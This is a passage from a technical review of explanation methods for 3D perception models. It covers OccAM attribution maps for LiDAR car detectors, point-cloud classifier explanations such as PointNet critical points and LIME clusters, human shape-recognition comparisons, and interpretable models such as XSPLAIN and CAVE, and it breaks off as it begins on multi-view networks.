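Here $\tilde{c}$ is the new confidence, $C$ and $\tilde{C}$ are the two centres, and $\theta$ and $\tilde{\theta}$ are the headings in radians. The third factor measures the overlap after moving and turning one box onto the other, so it compares only their sizes. Suppose the detector still finds the car with a confidence of 0.8, but the centre has moved by 0.2 metres, the aligned overlap is 0.9 and the heading has changed by 0.1 radians. The similarity is then $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.52$. If several new boxes qualify, the highest similarity is used.

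The score of point $j$ is its average similarity over the runs in which the point was present:

$$\psi_j = \frac{\sum_i S^i\,\omega_j^i}{\sum_i \omega_j^i}$$

Here $S^i$ is the similarity in run $i$, and $\omega_j^i$ is 1 if OccAM kept the point in that run and 0 if not. Schinagl and colleagues used 3,000 runs per scan, which took about 50 seconds for PointPillars on one graphics card. They can also compute a map from a single factor of the similarity, such as heading or size. In their average maps for cars, the heading depended mainly on the roof, while the A-pillars (the struts beside the windscreen) mattered more for the size.

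### A car with two sufficient cues

These scores are easier to interpret with a hypothetical detector that finds a car if either the licence plate or the roof rail is present. Each fills one voxel, OccAM keeps every voxel with a probability of 0.5, and the similarity is 1 if the detector finds the car and 0 if it doesn't. The plate and the rail each score 1.0, because the detector always finds the car when either is present. A voxel on a nearby wall has no influence but still scores 0.75, because the detector fails only when both cues are missing and so finds the car in three quarters of the runs that include the wall voxel. The table adds a second detector, which needs both cues.

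| The detector needs | OccAM: plate or rail | OccAM: irrelevant voxel | Drop after removing only the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Both cues | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

Irrelevant points score what the detector achieves on average when points are deleted at random, rather than zero, so colours on the map are meaningful only relative to the background. Scores can't be compared across detections, since the wall in the first row scores higher than the plate in the second.

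The zero in the last column reflects the same limitation that occlusion has in photographs. OccAM's random deletion reveals both cues because some runs remove one cue and test the other on its own.

A removal rate that suits redundant cues can hide cues that work only together. If OccAM keeps only 15 per cent of the voxels, the wall's score in the first row falls to $1 - 0.85^2 = 0.28$ while the plate's stays at 1.0, so the plate stands out much more clearly. For the detector that needs both cues, the plate then scores 0.15 and the wall 0.02, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.25 to 0.13.

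At 15 per cent, a voxel is present in about 450 of the 3,000 runs, and chance would typically shift the wall's score in the first row by about 0.02. With 100 runs, the shift would be about 0.12. This agrees with the real maps from Schinagl and colleagues, which were very noisy after 100 runs and hardly improved beyond 3,000.

Real models also have far more than two redundant cues. *Kinematic Causal Attribution* (2026) reports that the predictions of point-cloud video models barely change when points are removed in random order. Maps from an OccAM-style method that masked single points had an area under the deletion curve (lower is better) of 0.853, compared with 0.233 for maps made by removing whole regions. This supports deleting points in groups, as OccAM does.

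Even a perfect OccAM map doesn't show that the plate and the rail can replace each other, because it scores each point but not the pair. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) proposes explaining image detectors by scoring patches jointly, using Shapley values and interactions. For a detected surfboard, the version that inserts patches highlighted the board and the sea around it, while the version that deletes patches highlighted only the board.

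### What it means to remove a 3D point

Deleting a point is not a smooth operation, so gradient methods need a substitute. One earlier method for classifiers of single objects moves points to the centre of the object, on the assumption that a point there carries no information. Schinagl and colleagues accept this for shapes sampled from CAD models, which have points on the surface and none inside. In a LiDAR scan of a car, however, the far side has no points because the laser can't reach it, and there may be points inside the car, for example on a driver scanned through the side window. A point moved to the centre might then look like part of a person and could add evidence for a car.

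For Integrated Gradients, You et al. instead moved the object's points towards the nearest corner of a region around the object. This keeps the points away from the driver's seat but squeezes them all together at the corner, a pattern no scanner would record.

OccAM's deletion is closer to something that happens on the road. Schinagl and colleagues argue that neighbouring points often go missing together when one object partly hides another. But a real obstacle returns points of its own, and if the roof rail were really absent, the laser beam would continue and perhaps hit a building behind the car. Deletion removes the rail's points without adding any from an obstacle or the background.

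Gaps in the point cloud can also lead a detector to report an object. PointPillars sometimes kept detecting an object after Schinagl and colleagues had removed every point inside its box, and their maps attributed detections with empty boxes to distinctive gaps in the ground points. A car blocks the laser and leaves a shadow with no ground points, and the detector seems to have learned the shape of that shadow. Deleting ground points at random may therefore create part of a shadow as well as destroy one. As with unfamiliar fillers in photographs, the gap left by the deletion could itself change the output.

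### Do the maps find the points that matter?

Schinagl et al. tested their maps by deleting points inside the detected boxes. Deleting the highest-scoring points first degraded detections faster than random deletion, while deleting the lowest-scoring points first degraded them more slowly. They kept the random deletions inside the boxes too, because a baseline that deleted points from distant buildings would have been too easy to beat. You et al. also tested Integrated Gradients maps averaged over many cars. Removing the regions that the average map ranked highest made the detector stop detecting cars sooner than removing random regions.

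For correctly detected objects, the point OccAM scored highest lay inside the annotated box in 90.04 per cent of cases. The boxes in KITTI, the driving dataset used for the test, leave out side mirrors, and enlarging the boxes by 10 per cent raised the figure to 97.24 per cent. The test measures agreement with the annotators, so a map that correctly attributed a detection to a laser shadow outside the box would fail.

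A random order is a weak baseline. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FFAM*, compared OccAM with other explanation methods. Their own method, FFAM, splits the detector's internal features into recurring components, adds these up, and uses gradients to pick out what matters for one detection. Unlike OccAM, it needs access to the network's internals. ODAM, a method for image detectors, also weights internal features by gradients. The tests used two detectors, SECOND on KITTI and CenterPoint on the larger Waymo dataset.

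| Method | Deletion: KITTI | Deletion: Waymo | Insertion: KITTI | Insertion: Waymo | Highest point in box: KITTI | Highest point in box: Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.335 | 0.332 | 0.797 | 0.805 | 9.3% | 2.8% |
| ODAM | 0.134 | 0.252 | 0.885 | 0.853 | 90.1% | 91.7% |
| OccAM | 0.286 | 0.562 | 0.863 | 0.871 | 94.6% | 69.1% |
| FFAM | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.907 | 0.897 | 99.1% | 97.5% |

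On Waymo, OccAM has the second-best insertion result but the worst deletion result. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor deletion result to the larger number of points in Waymo scans, which makes it harder for random masks to cover the possible combinations of points. They ran OccAM with its official settings, and more runs or a different removal rate might have improved the result.

Another of their measures is unfair to OccAM. They calculated the share of a map's total score that falls inside the object's box, which on KITTI was only 2.3 per cent for OccAM, compared with 66.4 per cent for FFAM. The invented detector shows how a correct map can get such a low share. If 100 points on the plate and rail score 1.0 and 10,000 irrelevant points score 0.75, the relevant points hold only 1.3 per cent of the total. Subtracting the background level first would make the comparison more meaningful.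 The deletion results don't have this problem because they depend only on the order of the points.

Liu and colleagues made these comparisons only on well-detected objects, so the results are weak evidence about maps of false detections, the maps an engineer would most want to see.

### The trailer and the licence plate

OccAM's average maps for cars show high scores on licence plates, which reflect laser light strongly, and on roof rails and window pillars. Schinagl and colleagues used these findings to interpret two false detections by PointPillars. The detector labelled a rubbish container as a car, and the map showed high scores along the container's upper rear edge, which they say the detector mistook for a roof rail. It also labelled a trailer as a car, and they write that the licence plate had obviously misled it.

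They don't report editing either scene to check. Their closest test was training another PointPillars without reflectance values. Its average map emphasised the edges of cars more. This supports the idea that reflectance makes plates important to the original detector, but it concerns a different model and the average car, and it doesn't show whether the trailer would still have received the same label without its plate.

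The explanation is plausible, and testing it would have taken little effort. The engineer could keep the plate's points in place, to avoid making a gap, and lower their reflectance to that of the surrounding metal. If the "car" detection disappears, the plate was necessary for it. If the detection stays, the trailer's shape may have been enough on its own, as in the example with the plate and the rail, and the engineer would have to change both. A more convincing test would add a plate's reflectance to other trailers that the detector had handled correctly, much like pasting the copyright tag onto the sports car.

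Changes to an object's shape are harder to make realistic. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) build altered scenes from circles and rectangles and calculate where the laser beams would hit them. An algorithm searches for an arrangement close to the original scene that makes the robot's controller produce a chosen output. Their scanner measures only a single plane, but in 3D the same calculation would replace the points on a deleted roof rail with points on whatever is behind the car.

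### Sorting detections without a human reader

Nobody can inspect an attribution map for every box in a large dataset. Gu, Abdelzad and Czarnecki (2022), in *XC*, tried to use these maps to separate true detections from false ones automatically. PointPillars first turns the point cloud into a grid of learned features seen from above. Gu et al. avoided the problem of gradients for points by computing attributions for the cells of this grid. Each cell covers 16 by 16 centimetres of ground in their KITTI models, and the maps don't show which points within it mattered, or at what height.

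Gu and colleagues' "explanation concentration" is the share of the attribution that falls inside the detected box, after discarding weak values. One version adds up the attributions and another counts the cells. Suppose three cells inside the box have attributions of 0.4 each and one cell outside has 3.6. The sum gives $1.2/4.8 = 0.25$ and the count gives $3/4 = 0.75$. Counting usually worked better, probably because it limits the effect of cells with extreme values. They also computed positive and negative attributions separately.

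The table shows how well several scores separate true from false detections. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen true detection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5. The concentration rows use the count of cells with negative attributions, the version of the score that most often performed best.

| Score | KITTI: all | KITTI: pedestrians | Waymo: all | Waymo: pedestrians |
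|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the scanner | 0.669 | 0.779 | 0.609 | 0.528 |
| Number of points in the box | 0.720 | 0.832 | 0.701 | 0.614 |
| Concentration, Integrated Gradients | 0.869 | 0.754 | 0.766 | 0.545 |
| Concentration, plain gradient | 0.908 | 0.894 | 0.793 | 0.651 |
| The detector's own class score | 0.971 | 0.958 | 0.965 | 0.927 |

Gu and colleagues emphasise improvements of more than 100 per cent over simple baselines. On a measure of precision for KITTI pedestrians, the number of points reached 0.250 and concentration 0.572. But the class score, which the detector already outputs with every detection, reached 0.759 and beat concentration on every measure.

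A small network that combined the class score with four concentration scores did slightly better than the class score alone. The largest gain was for pedestrians with fewer than 100 points, where the same measure of precision rose from 0.492 to 0.540. Gu and colleagues duplicated the detections before splitting them into training and test sets, so copies of the same detection could end up in both. Their network has only about 20 parameters and could hardly have memorised thousands of boxes, but a clean split would have made this small gain more credible.

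The plain gradient beat Integrated Gradients on pedestrians because Integrated Gradients includes a factor that gives zero attribution to black pixels in photographs and to empty cells in LiDAR scans. Most of the space outside a box is empty, so even false detections have attributions that look concentrated inside it. Removing the factor raised Integrated Gradients' average precision score for pedestrians from 0.149 to 0.321, still well below the plain gradient's 0.547. Gu and colleagues add that empty space can be evidence, since cars in a scan are mostly hollow and pedestrians are not.

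Concentration can flag a suspicious box, but it doesn't explain the error. Liu and colleagues averaged the FFAM maps of true and false detections separately and found that the two averages looked similar. They conclude that the detector reports a false object because it detects a familiar pattern. They suspect that noise and sparse points are the causes, since false detections had about a third of the point density of true ones. However, they counted a correctly labelled car as false if its box overlapped the annotated one by 70 per cent or less. Some of their false detections may therefore be real cars with badly placed boxes, whose maps would look like those of other cars.

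### Driving-perception studies from 2025 and 2026

Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, tested a camera-based pedestrian detector with D-RISE, the image method that OccAM extends to point clouds. The area under the deletion curve was strongly correlated with the confidence of the original detection (0.70 and 0.82 in two datasets). A low-confidence detection starts with a low score that cannot fall much further, so its area is small and its map looks faithful. The same problem affects any comparison between maps of high-confidence true detections and maps of low-confidence false ones. When Florez-Zela compared only detections of similar confidence, the maps were still less faithful in one dataset than in the other. He included only pedestrians that the detector had found. *EIVE* (2026), which explains image detectors on street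 scenes and other pictures, likewise computes its scores on valid detections.

Other researchers study failures without explaining individual decisions. *LFA* (2026) trains a monitor to recognise from a camera-based detector's internal activity when the detector has missed at least one object in the current frame. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) relates disagreements between a camera detector and a LiDAR detector to attributes of the object. Both deal with missed objects, which a map of a detection can't do, but neither shows what in the scan led to a particular error.

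Removal also serves as a standard for judging other explanations. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) studied a driving planner that receives a list of objects and plans a speed and a path. They removed each object in turn in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average, and checked whether the planner's attention weights identified the same objects. In the best-performing setting, the weights identified 98.3 per cent of the relevant objects on straight roads with one lane in each direction, but only 48.6 per cent on straight multi-lane roads with two relevant objects.

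Their standard removes one object at a time, so it can miss objects whose effects overlap. If two slow vehicles drive close together in front of the car, both may count as irrelevant because removing either one leaves the other in the way. Attention to them would then count as a false alarm. This could explain some of attention's many apparent false alarms, but probably not the relevant objects it missed.

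None of this work appears to test explanations on people, and there seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which participants used an explanation to predict or diagnose a driving detector's errors, from LiDAR or from camera images. The trailer would be a good starting point for such a study. One group could study maps of several false "car" detections while another sees only the boxes. Both groups would then predict, without maps, which new objects the detector will mistake for cars. If licence plates mislead the detector, the group that saw the maps should pick objects with plates more often.

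## Point-cloud classifiers: explanation methods and human shape recognition

A point-cloud classifier has a simpler task than a LiDAR detector because it receives the points of a single object and only has to name it. Researchers often test these classifiers on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed (CAD) objects in 40 categories, and usually sample 1,024 points from the surface of each object. Much of the work on explaining point-cloud classifiers uses PointNet, a 2017 classifier whose design lets researchers work out which points can affect its answer.

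### The points that decide the class

PointNet runs the same small network on every point separately and turns the coordinates of point $x_i$ into $K$ features, $h_1(x_i), \dots, h_K(x_i)$. It then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points:

$$u_k = \max_i h_k(x_i)$$

This step, max-pooling, makes the order of the points irrelevant. It also discards most of the input, because the rest of the network receives only the $K$ maxima. The points that supply at least one maximum are called critical points. The table shows four points of an imaginary chair and three features. An asterisk marks the largest value in each column.

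| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip of a leg | 0.9* | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Middle of the seat | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Corner of the seat | 0.5 | 0.8* | 0.1 |
| Top of the backrest | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6* |

The middle of the seat supplies no maximum, so deleting it leaves the class scores unchanged. (PointNet also has two small networks that align the object first, and a point could still affect the scores through those.) Deleting the corner of the seat lowers feature 2 only from 0.8 to 0.7, because the top of the backrest then supplies the maximum. A critical point can therefore be easy to replace.

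There are at most $K$ critical points, but $K$ is 1,024 in the original PointNet, which is also the usual number of input points. The critical points are few only if the same points have the maximum value for many features. That seems to happen, since Galus, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *XSPLAIN*, say that networks with max-pooling tend to focus on isolated outlying points instead of dense regions.

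Max pooling passes the input gradient only to the points that supplied a maximum, called critical points, so a gradient map is dark everywhere else. The map is correct, but for a chair it might highlight only the tip of a leg, a corner and a few dots on the backrest. A person can't tell from these whether the network responds to the length of the leg, its thinness or the outline of the whole chair. The map also omits points whose values were just below the maximum. If an engineer deletes the highlighted points, neighbouring points may take their place and the network may still classify the object as a chair.

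### Scoring groups of points

Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs*, score groups of points with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's scores on altered inputs. They first pick cluster centres that lie far apart, then assign each point to a nearby centre with the k-means algorithm. An object of 1,024 points split into 128 clusters has about eight points in each. They make 1,000 incomplete copies of the object by deleting random selections of clusters, then fit the linear model to PointNet's scores for these copies. PointNet's max-pooling works with any number of points, so the deleted points don't need to be replaced.

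To compare methods, Tan and Kotthaus deleted the points with the most positive scores from 1,000 ModelNet40 objects, then separately those with the most negative scores, and recorded how PointNet's class score changed each time. They subtracted the effect of deleting random points and calculated

$$\bar p = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i\big(S_{\text{pos}} - S_{\text{rdm}},\; S_{\text{neg}} - S_{\text{rdm}}\big),$$

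where $\rho_i$ is the correlation between the two series for object $i$. If the class score steadily falls in one series and rises in the other, the result is close to 1. They call this measure plausibility, but it is a removal test and therefore concerns faithfulness.

| Method | Top 15% deleted | Top 30% deleted | Top 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on clusters | 0.622 | 0.531 | 0.372 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.484 | 0.366 | 0.236 |
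| KernelSHAP | −0.205 | −0.257 | −0.256 |
| Input gradient | −0.574 | −0.569 | −0.672 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.741 | −0.695 | −0.623 |

The negative values for the input gradient are weaker evidence against it than they seem. A gradient's sign only shows which way to move a point, so both the "positive" and "negative" groups consist of critical points, and deleting either group lowers the score. LIME has an advantage in this test because its fitting procedure also deletes clusters. That can't fully explain its success, because KernelSHAP is fitted in a similar way and did badly. Tan and Kotthaus suspect that KernelSHAP gives too much weight to samples in which little of the object remains.

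Tan and Kotthaus's supplementary results suggest that coarser grouping makes maps less faithful. With 128 clusters, the linear model reproduced only about a third of the variation in PointNet's scores ($R^2 = 0.35$, or 0.25 after adjusting for the number of clusters). With 20 clusters, the figure was 0.24. Treating every point as its own cluster raised it to 0.88, but a model with 1,024 weights can closely fit almost any scores for 1,000 samples. The removal scores also improved with more clusters. One reason coarse maps are less faithful is that a cluster containing a point worth 0.3 and another worth −0.3 gets a total of zero and looks irrelevant. Tan and Kotthaus chose 128 clusters as a compromise because they found maps of single points harder to understand.

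Tan and Kotthaus also used the maps to examine PointNet's errors. In misclassified bathtubs, the tap contributed most to the wrong label, and they suggest that too few bathtubs in the training data had taps. They don't report deleting the tap and running PointNet again, which could have confirmed this. PointNet labelled some flower pots "plant", and the maps highlighted the plant above the pot. Tan and Kotthaus blame the dataset, since either label is reasonable for a pot with a plant in it.

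### Segments that people can name

A cluster can still include points from both a chair's seat and its leg. Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel (2025), in *XAI for Point Cloud Data Using Perturbations Based on Meaningful Segmentation*, replaced clusters with parts such as wings, engines and fuselage. They trained 16 segmentation networks, one for each kind of object in their dataset, to divide an object into these parts. They measured a part's importance as the absolute change in the class score after removing it. Because the change is absolute, a part that lowers the class score can look as important as one that raises it.

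Mulawade and colleagues remove a part by moving all its points onto one randomly chosen point of the remaining object. They found that the choice of point didn't affect the output. This follows from max-pooling in their PointNet-based classifier, because duplicating a point can't raise any maximum. The choice may matter for networks that are sensitive to point density, although the paper presents the method as suitable for any classifier.

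Their main argument against clusters is that the maps change with the number of clusters. With three clusters, the most important region of a chair was its top, but with 12 it was a front corner of the seat and the bottom of a leg. Both maps could be right, because removing a third of a chair is a different intervention from removing a twelfth of it. Using named parts fixes the size of the pieces, but the map still depends on that size. When Mulawade and colleagues split a motorbike's wheels into front and rear, the front wheel had more influence than the rear, a difference the earlier map could not show because it treated both wheels as one segment.

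The aeroplane maps from Mulawade and colleagues are readable but can easily mislead. The wings were the most important part in four aeroplanes with two engines each, while the fuselage was the most important in four others with four engines each. This difference may not mean that the classifier uses the wings less in the second group, because the engines are a separate part and stay in place when the wings are removed. Mulawade and colleagues point out that two engines on each side preserve more of the aeroplane's overall shape. Removing the wings and engines together would test this explanation.

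The method is also vulnerable to classification errors, because the classifier's answer determines which segmentation network it uses. If the classifier mistakes a chair for a table, the software divides the chair into table parts unless a person selects the right network. The segmentation networks were only 65 to 80 per cent accurate. Mulawade and colleagues demonstrate their method on examples, without removal scores or a user study. They make a good case that people can name what the maps highlight, but they do not measure whether the maps describe the classifier better than cluster maps do.

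### A benchmark with conflicting rankings

A benchmark published in 2026 compares explanation methods on three kinds of 3D data: chest CT scans with four levels of COVID-19 severity, ModelNet40 objects converted into small cubes (voxels), and point clouds of real objects scanned indoors. It covers Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, the input gradient and occlusion. It also covers the attention maps of a network with built-in attention, but only for the CT scans and voxels. The point clouds are classified by PointNet++, a successor to PointNet that pools points in stages.

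The benchmark has three measures. "Correctness" is a deletion test, "completeness" is an insertion test, and "compactness" measures how concentrated the map is. The benchmark had no human participants, and compactness doesn't guarantee readability, since a map of a few critical points would be very compact and still hard to understand.

The paper reports its results inconsistently. In one place, Grad-CAM has the highest correctness on all three datasets and occlusion has the lowest. In the later discussion, Integrated Gradients and occlusion did best throughout, and Grad-CAM did poorly on the CT scans and point clouds. Occlusion gives the most compact maps according to one passage, but the attention network does according to another. The samples are also small, with at most five objects per class, or 20 in total for the CT scans. An engineer can't use the benchmark to choose a method, although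 its conclusion that no method is best for every kind of data may well be right.

The benchmark "removes" a point from a point cloud by moving it to the centre of the object, which may add misleading evidence, as with LiDAR scans.

### Recognising sparse, inverted and blocky shapes

Researchers can also compare a network with people without using maps, by changing the objects and recording whether each still recognises them, as in the timed test with partly hidden photographs. Fu, Kellman and Lu (2025), in *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models*, did this with 70 ModelNet40 objects from ten categories, including chairs, lamps and pianos. Participants watched a rotating cloud of black points for three seconds and chose one of the ten names. The networks had learned all 40 categories, but Fu and colleagues compared only their scores for these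 ten.

They tested two networks, DGCNN and Point Transformer. DGCNN compares each point with its 20 nearest neighbours and updates these neighbourhoods from layer to layer, but keeps all the points until the end. Point Transformer weights a point's neighbours by how similar they are to it. It also downsamples between layers, reducing the number of points so that each remaining point summarises a larger region.

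In the first experiment, Fu and colleagues deleted random points. This hardly affected recognition by Point Transformer or by the 55 participants who saw upright objects.

| Points kept | People | Point Transformer | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88.9% | not stated | 64.3% |
| 20% | 86.4% | 87.1% | 48.6% |

Each condition had only 70 objects, so a single object changes a score by 1.4 percentage points, and people and Point Transformer were practically equal at 20 per cent. DGCNN recognised 34 objects and Point Transformer 61, a difference too large to be chance.

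Another 47 participants saw the objects upside down. They did worse than the upright group but consistently better than both networks. Point Transformer again did better than DGCNN and lost less accuracy, particularly when there were few points. The networks' training had included randomly dropped points and changes of size and position, but apparently no inverted objects. People have often seen upside-down cups and chairs, so some of their advantage may come from experience rather than a better way of representing shapes.

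The second experiment kept each object's overall shape but disturbed its local surface. Fu and colleagues rebuilt the objects from small cubes and sampled new points from the cubes' surfaces. The accuracy of the 60 human participants fell from 93.8 per cent with the smallest cubes to 91.8, 84.3 and finally 66.8 per cent as the cubes grew. Point Transformer's accuracy declined gradually in much the same way. DGCNN's accuracy was still 95.7 per cent with the second-largest cubes, then dropped to 74.3 per cent with the largest.

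DGCNN was more accurate than people at both of the coarsest settings. With 70 objects, the lead of 74.3 to 66.8 per cent could be due to chance, but the lead of 95.7 to 84.3 per cent is more convincing. Fu and colleagues call DGCNN brittle because its accuracy drops suddenly. That is a reasonable description of how it differs from people as the objects get harder, but it doesn't make DGCNN worse at the task.

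The Lego result also complicates Fu and colleagues' argument that DGCNN relies too much on local geometry. If it did, replacing smooth surfaces with steps should have reduced its accuracy even when the cubes were small, yet it handled the change better than people did until the cubes were very large. DGCNN may have trouble with sparse objects for a more specific reason. Twenty neighbours make up 2 per cent of a full object's points but 10 per cent when only a fifth of the points remain, so DGCNN has to compare points over much larger distances than it usually did in training.

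### Tracing the difference to downsampling

To find out why Point Transformer handles sparse objects so well, Fu and colleagues removed individual components from it. Removing attention or the encoding of each point's position lowered accuracy only mildly. Removing downsampling made little difference when objects had many points but caused a large drop when they had few. Adding downsampling to DGCNN raised its accuracy with 20 per cent of the points from 48.6 to 82.9 per cent.

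The second result is particularly convincing because the same change works in a different network. It identifies a cause of the robustness, which an attribution map of either network could not have shown. Fu and colleagues suggest that downsampling forces a network to combine local details into a global shape. Downsampling may also help more simply, by making the later layers always work with sparse points, even in training.

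Downsampling also raised the correlation between DGCNN's accuracy and people's accuracy across conditions from 0.545 to 0.721, compared with 0.711 for the original Point Transformer. The paper reports overwhelming statistical evidence for this increase, which is hard to understand if each condition counts once, because there were only 18. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the same conditions are difficult for people and the network, and the two could still rely on different parts of the chair.

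### Building the explanation into the model

Because post-hoc explanations are hard to check, some researchers have abandoned them. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (Pham, Jesslen and colleagues, 2026) gives the central reason, which is that a post-hoc method only approximates what the model computes. If the steps that produce the answer are understandable, there is no separate explanation to check. This argument is sound for a model that is understandable throughout, such as a short list of rules, but weaker for 3D classifiers, because the understandable part usually sits on top of an ordinary neural network.

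XSPLAIN, by Galus and colleagues, classifies objects made of Gaussian splats, which are small blurred ellipsoids with a position, size, orientation and opacity. It starts with a PointNet-style network but divides the space into $7 \times 7 \times 7$ cells, pools the features within each cell and averages the results over all 343 cells. This keeps track of roughly where each feature came from. To explain a classification, it selects the features that contributed most, shows the cell where each is strongest, and adds training objects in which the same feature is strong. The user can then see which part of the object resembles part of a training object.

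Galus and colleagues also mix the features into new ones that are easier to illustrate. They multiply the averaged features $z$ by a rotation matrix $U$ and adjust the classifier's weights $W$ to compensate:

$$W' = W U^\top, \qquad W'(Uz) = W U^\top U z = W z$$

The scores stay the same because $U^\top U$ is the identity matrix. When the network was instead trained for classification and readable features together, accuracy on one dataset fell from 88.0 per cent to between 62.5 and 72.6 per cent.

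Galus and colleagues describe XSPLAIN as interpretable by design, but it resembles a post-hoc explanation in that they learn the rotation after training and freezing the classifier, and the rotation changes none of the classifier's predictions. The explanation is also incomplete, because a feature's contribution depends on its average over all the cells, while the user sees only the cell where it peaks. If a feature is moderately active along the whole side of a car and slightly stronger at one headlight, the user sees only the headlight.

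The deletion test masked the five most active cells, which lowered accuracy by 6.8 per cent on a dataset of toys. The classifier therefore uses some evidence from these cells but can usually do without them. The drop is easiest to interpret when compared with the drop from masking five random cells that contain splats.

In the user study, 51 people each saw three objects with explanations from LIME, a version of SHAP for points, and XSPLAIN. For each object, they chose the best explanation and rated how confident each one made them that the classification was correct. XSPLAIN received 74 of the 153 choices (48.4 per cent), SHAP 51 and LIME 28. XSPLAIN also had the largest share of the highest confidence ratings. However, it was always "Method C", and this fixed position may have helped it. Its lead over SHAP was not statistically significant for either of the first two objects alone, and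 for the third the choices did not differ significantly from an even split. The lead was significant only when the researchers pooled the choices and treated each person's three answers as independent, which they acknowledge is not strictly correct.

As in the earlier studies with photographs, neither preference nor confidence shows that participants understood the classifier, and Galus and colleagues did not ask them to predict its answers for new objects.

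### Projecting concepts onto a mesh

Pham and colleagues built CAVE, which classifies photographs but represents each class by a 3D shape. It places features on the surface of an ellipsoid and groups them into 20 "concepts" per class, each covering a region such as the front of a motorbike. An ordinary network, ResNet-50, turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors $f_i$. CAVE compares these with the concept vectors $h_y^{(j)}$ of class $y$ and adds up the best matches:

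$$s_y = \sum_i \max_j\, f_i \cdot h_y^{(j)}$$

The explanation is faithful by construction in the sense that a person can read off exactly how much each concept added to the score, but the formula doesn't show how ResNet-50 computed $f_i$. Like a transformer patch, a feature vector from the middle of a cow can carry information about the grass, and CAVE would attribute its contribution to the concept "flank" without revealing this. To show a concept in the photograph, Pham and colleagues still need a post-hoc method. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which they had to adapt because the standard version lost part of the score.

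Interpretability did not make CAVE less accurate when it was trained with the true 3D orientation of each object. It classified 88.5 per cent of the photographs in the ImageNet3D dataset correctly, compared with 88.3 per cent for NOVUM, the less interpretable model it is based on. With estimated orientations, its accuracy was 84.6 per cent.

Pham and colleagues also proposed a measure called 3D consistency, which checks whether a concept refers to the same part of an object in different photographs. They take the concept's attribution map for each photograph, scale it to a total of 1, and project it onto a 3D mesh of the object, a surface made of triangles. If $\Omega(x)$ lists the attribution that lands on each triangle for photograph $x$, the score over $n$ photographs is

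$$1 - \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{x \neq x'} \big\lVert \Omega(x) - \Omega(x') \big\rVert_1.$$

Suppose a concept assigns 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to three triangles in one photograph and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in another. The absolute differences add up to 0.4, and subtracting half of that from 1 gives an agreement of 0.8 between the two maps. The mesh lets researchers compare a motorbike seen from the left with one seen from the front without marking the parts by hand.

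| Method | Ordinary photographs (Pascal3D+) | Partly hidden objects | Unusual conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAVE | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Best post-hoc methods, applied to NOVUM | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Best other interpretable model | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

CAVE scores best in every column, though only narrowly for partly hidden objects. On ordinary photographs, the best post-hoc methods were more consistent than every interpretable model except CAVE, so building interpretability into a model doesn't guarantee consistent concepts. However, these post-hoc methods had some advantage because NOVUM was trained with the true orientations.

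Consistency does not guarantee faithfulness. A map that always highlighted the front wheel of a motorbike would score well even if the classifier ignored wheels. The measure can also miss shortcuts, because it counts only attribution that lands on the object. According to the formula, a concept that responds only to grass would put no attribution on the mesh of a cow in any photograph, so all its maps would be identical and it would get a perfect score unless the software excludes such cases. The paper's separate comparison with parts that people have marked should catch such a concept, but it requires the annotations that 3D consistency was designed to avoid.

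The scores also depend on the object and on how accurately the software estimates its orientation. CAVE's consistency was 0.80 for television monitors and 0.17 for boats. The estimated orientation of the boats was off by 27 degrees on average. Pham and colleagues suspect that the software sometimes confuses the left and right sides of symmetrical objects. A concept can then move from one side of a boat to the other without affecting the classification, so a low score does not prove that the classifier uses the wrong evidence.

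## Multi-view 3D networks: interventions inside the model and human judgements

Unlike point-cloud classifiers, which receive an object's 3D shape as input, multi-view networks receive ordinary photographs and have to work out both the shape and the position of each camera. Classical software first finds points that appear in several photographs, then calculates the camera positions from these matches, and then locates each point by finding where the cameras' lines of sight to it meet.

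*DUSt3R* (Wang, Leroy and colleagues, 2023) replaced these stages with a single transformer. It takes two photographs and returns a 3D point for every pixel, with both sets of points in the first camera's coordinates. Other software then calculates the camera positions from the points. The points may not fit any real pair of cameras, so this calculation can fail. *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to hundreds of photographs. It outputs camera positions, depth and 3D points in one pass, and has almost no built-in geometry.

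These networks may match points between photographs, as the classical software does. They may also rely on learned priors, expectations from training about what chairs, rooms and streets look like. The difference matters in unfamiliar surroundings, where priors can mislead but the laws of geometry still hold.

### Measuring whether two cameras agree

Each pixel in a photograph corresponds to a line of sight from the camera. In a photograph of the same scene from a second camera, this line of sight appears as a line, and the matching pixel must lie on it. The 3 by 3 fundamental matrix $F$ describes this constraint for a given pair of cameras. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the coordinates of matching pixels in the first and second photographs, each with a 1 added at the end, then $x_2^\top F x_1 = 0$.

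The Sampson distance measures how far a pair of points is from meeting this condition:

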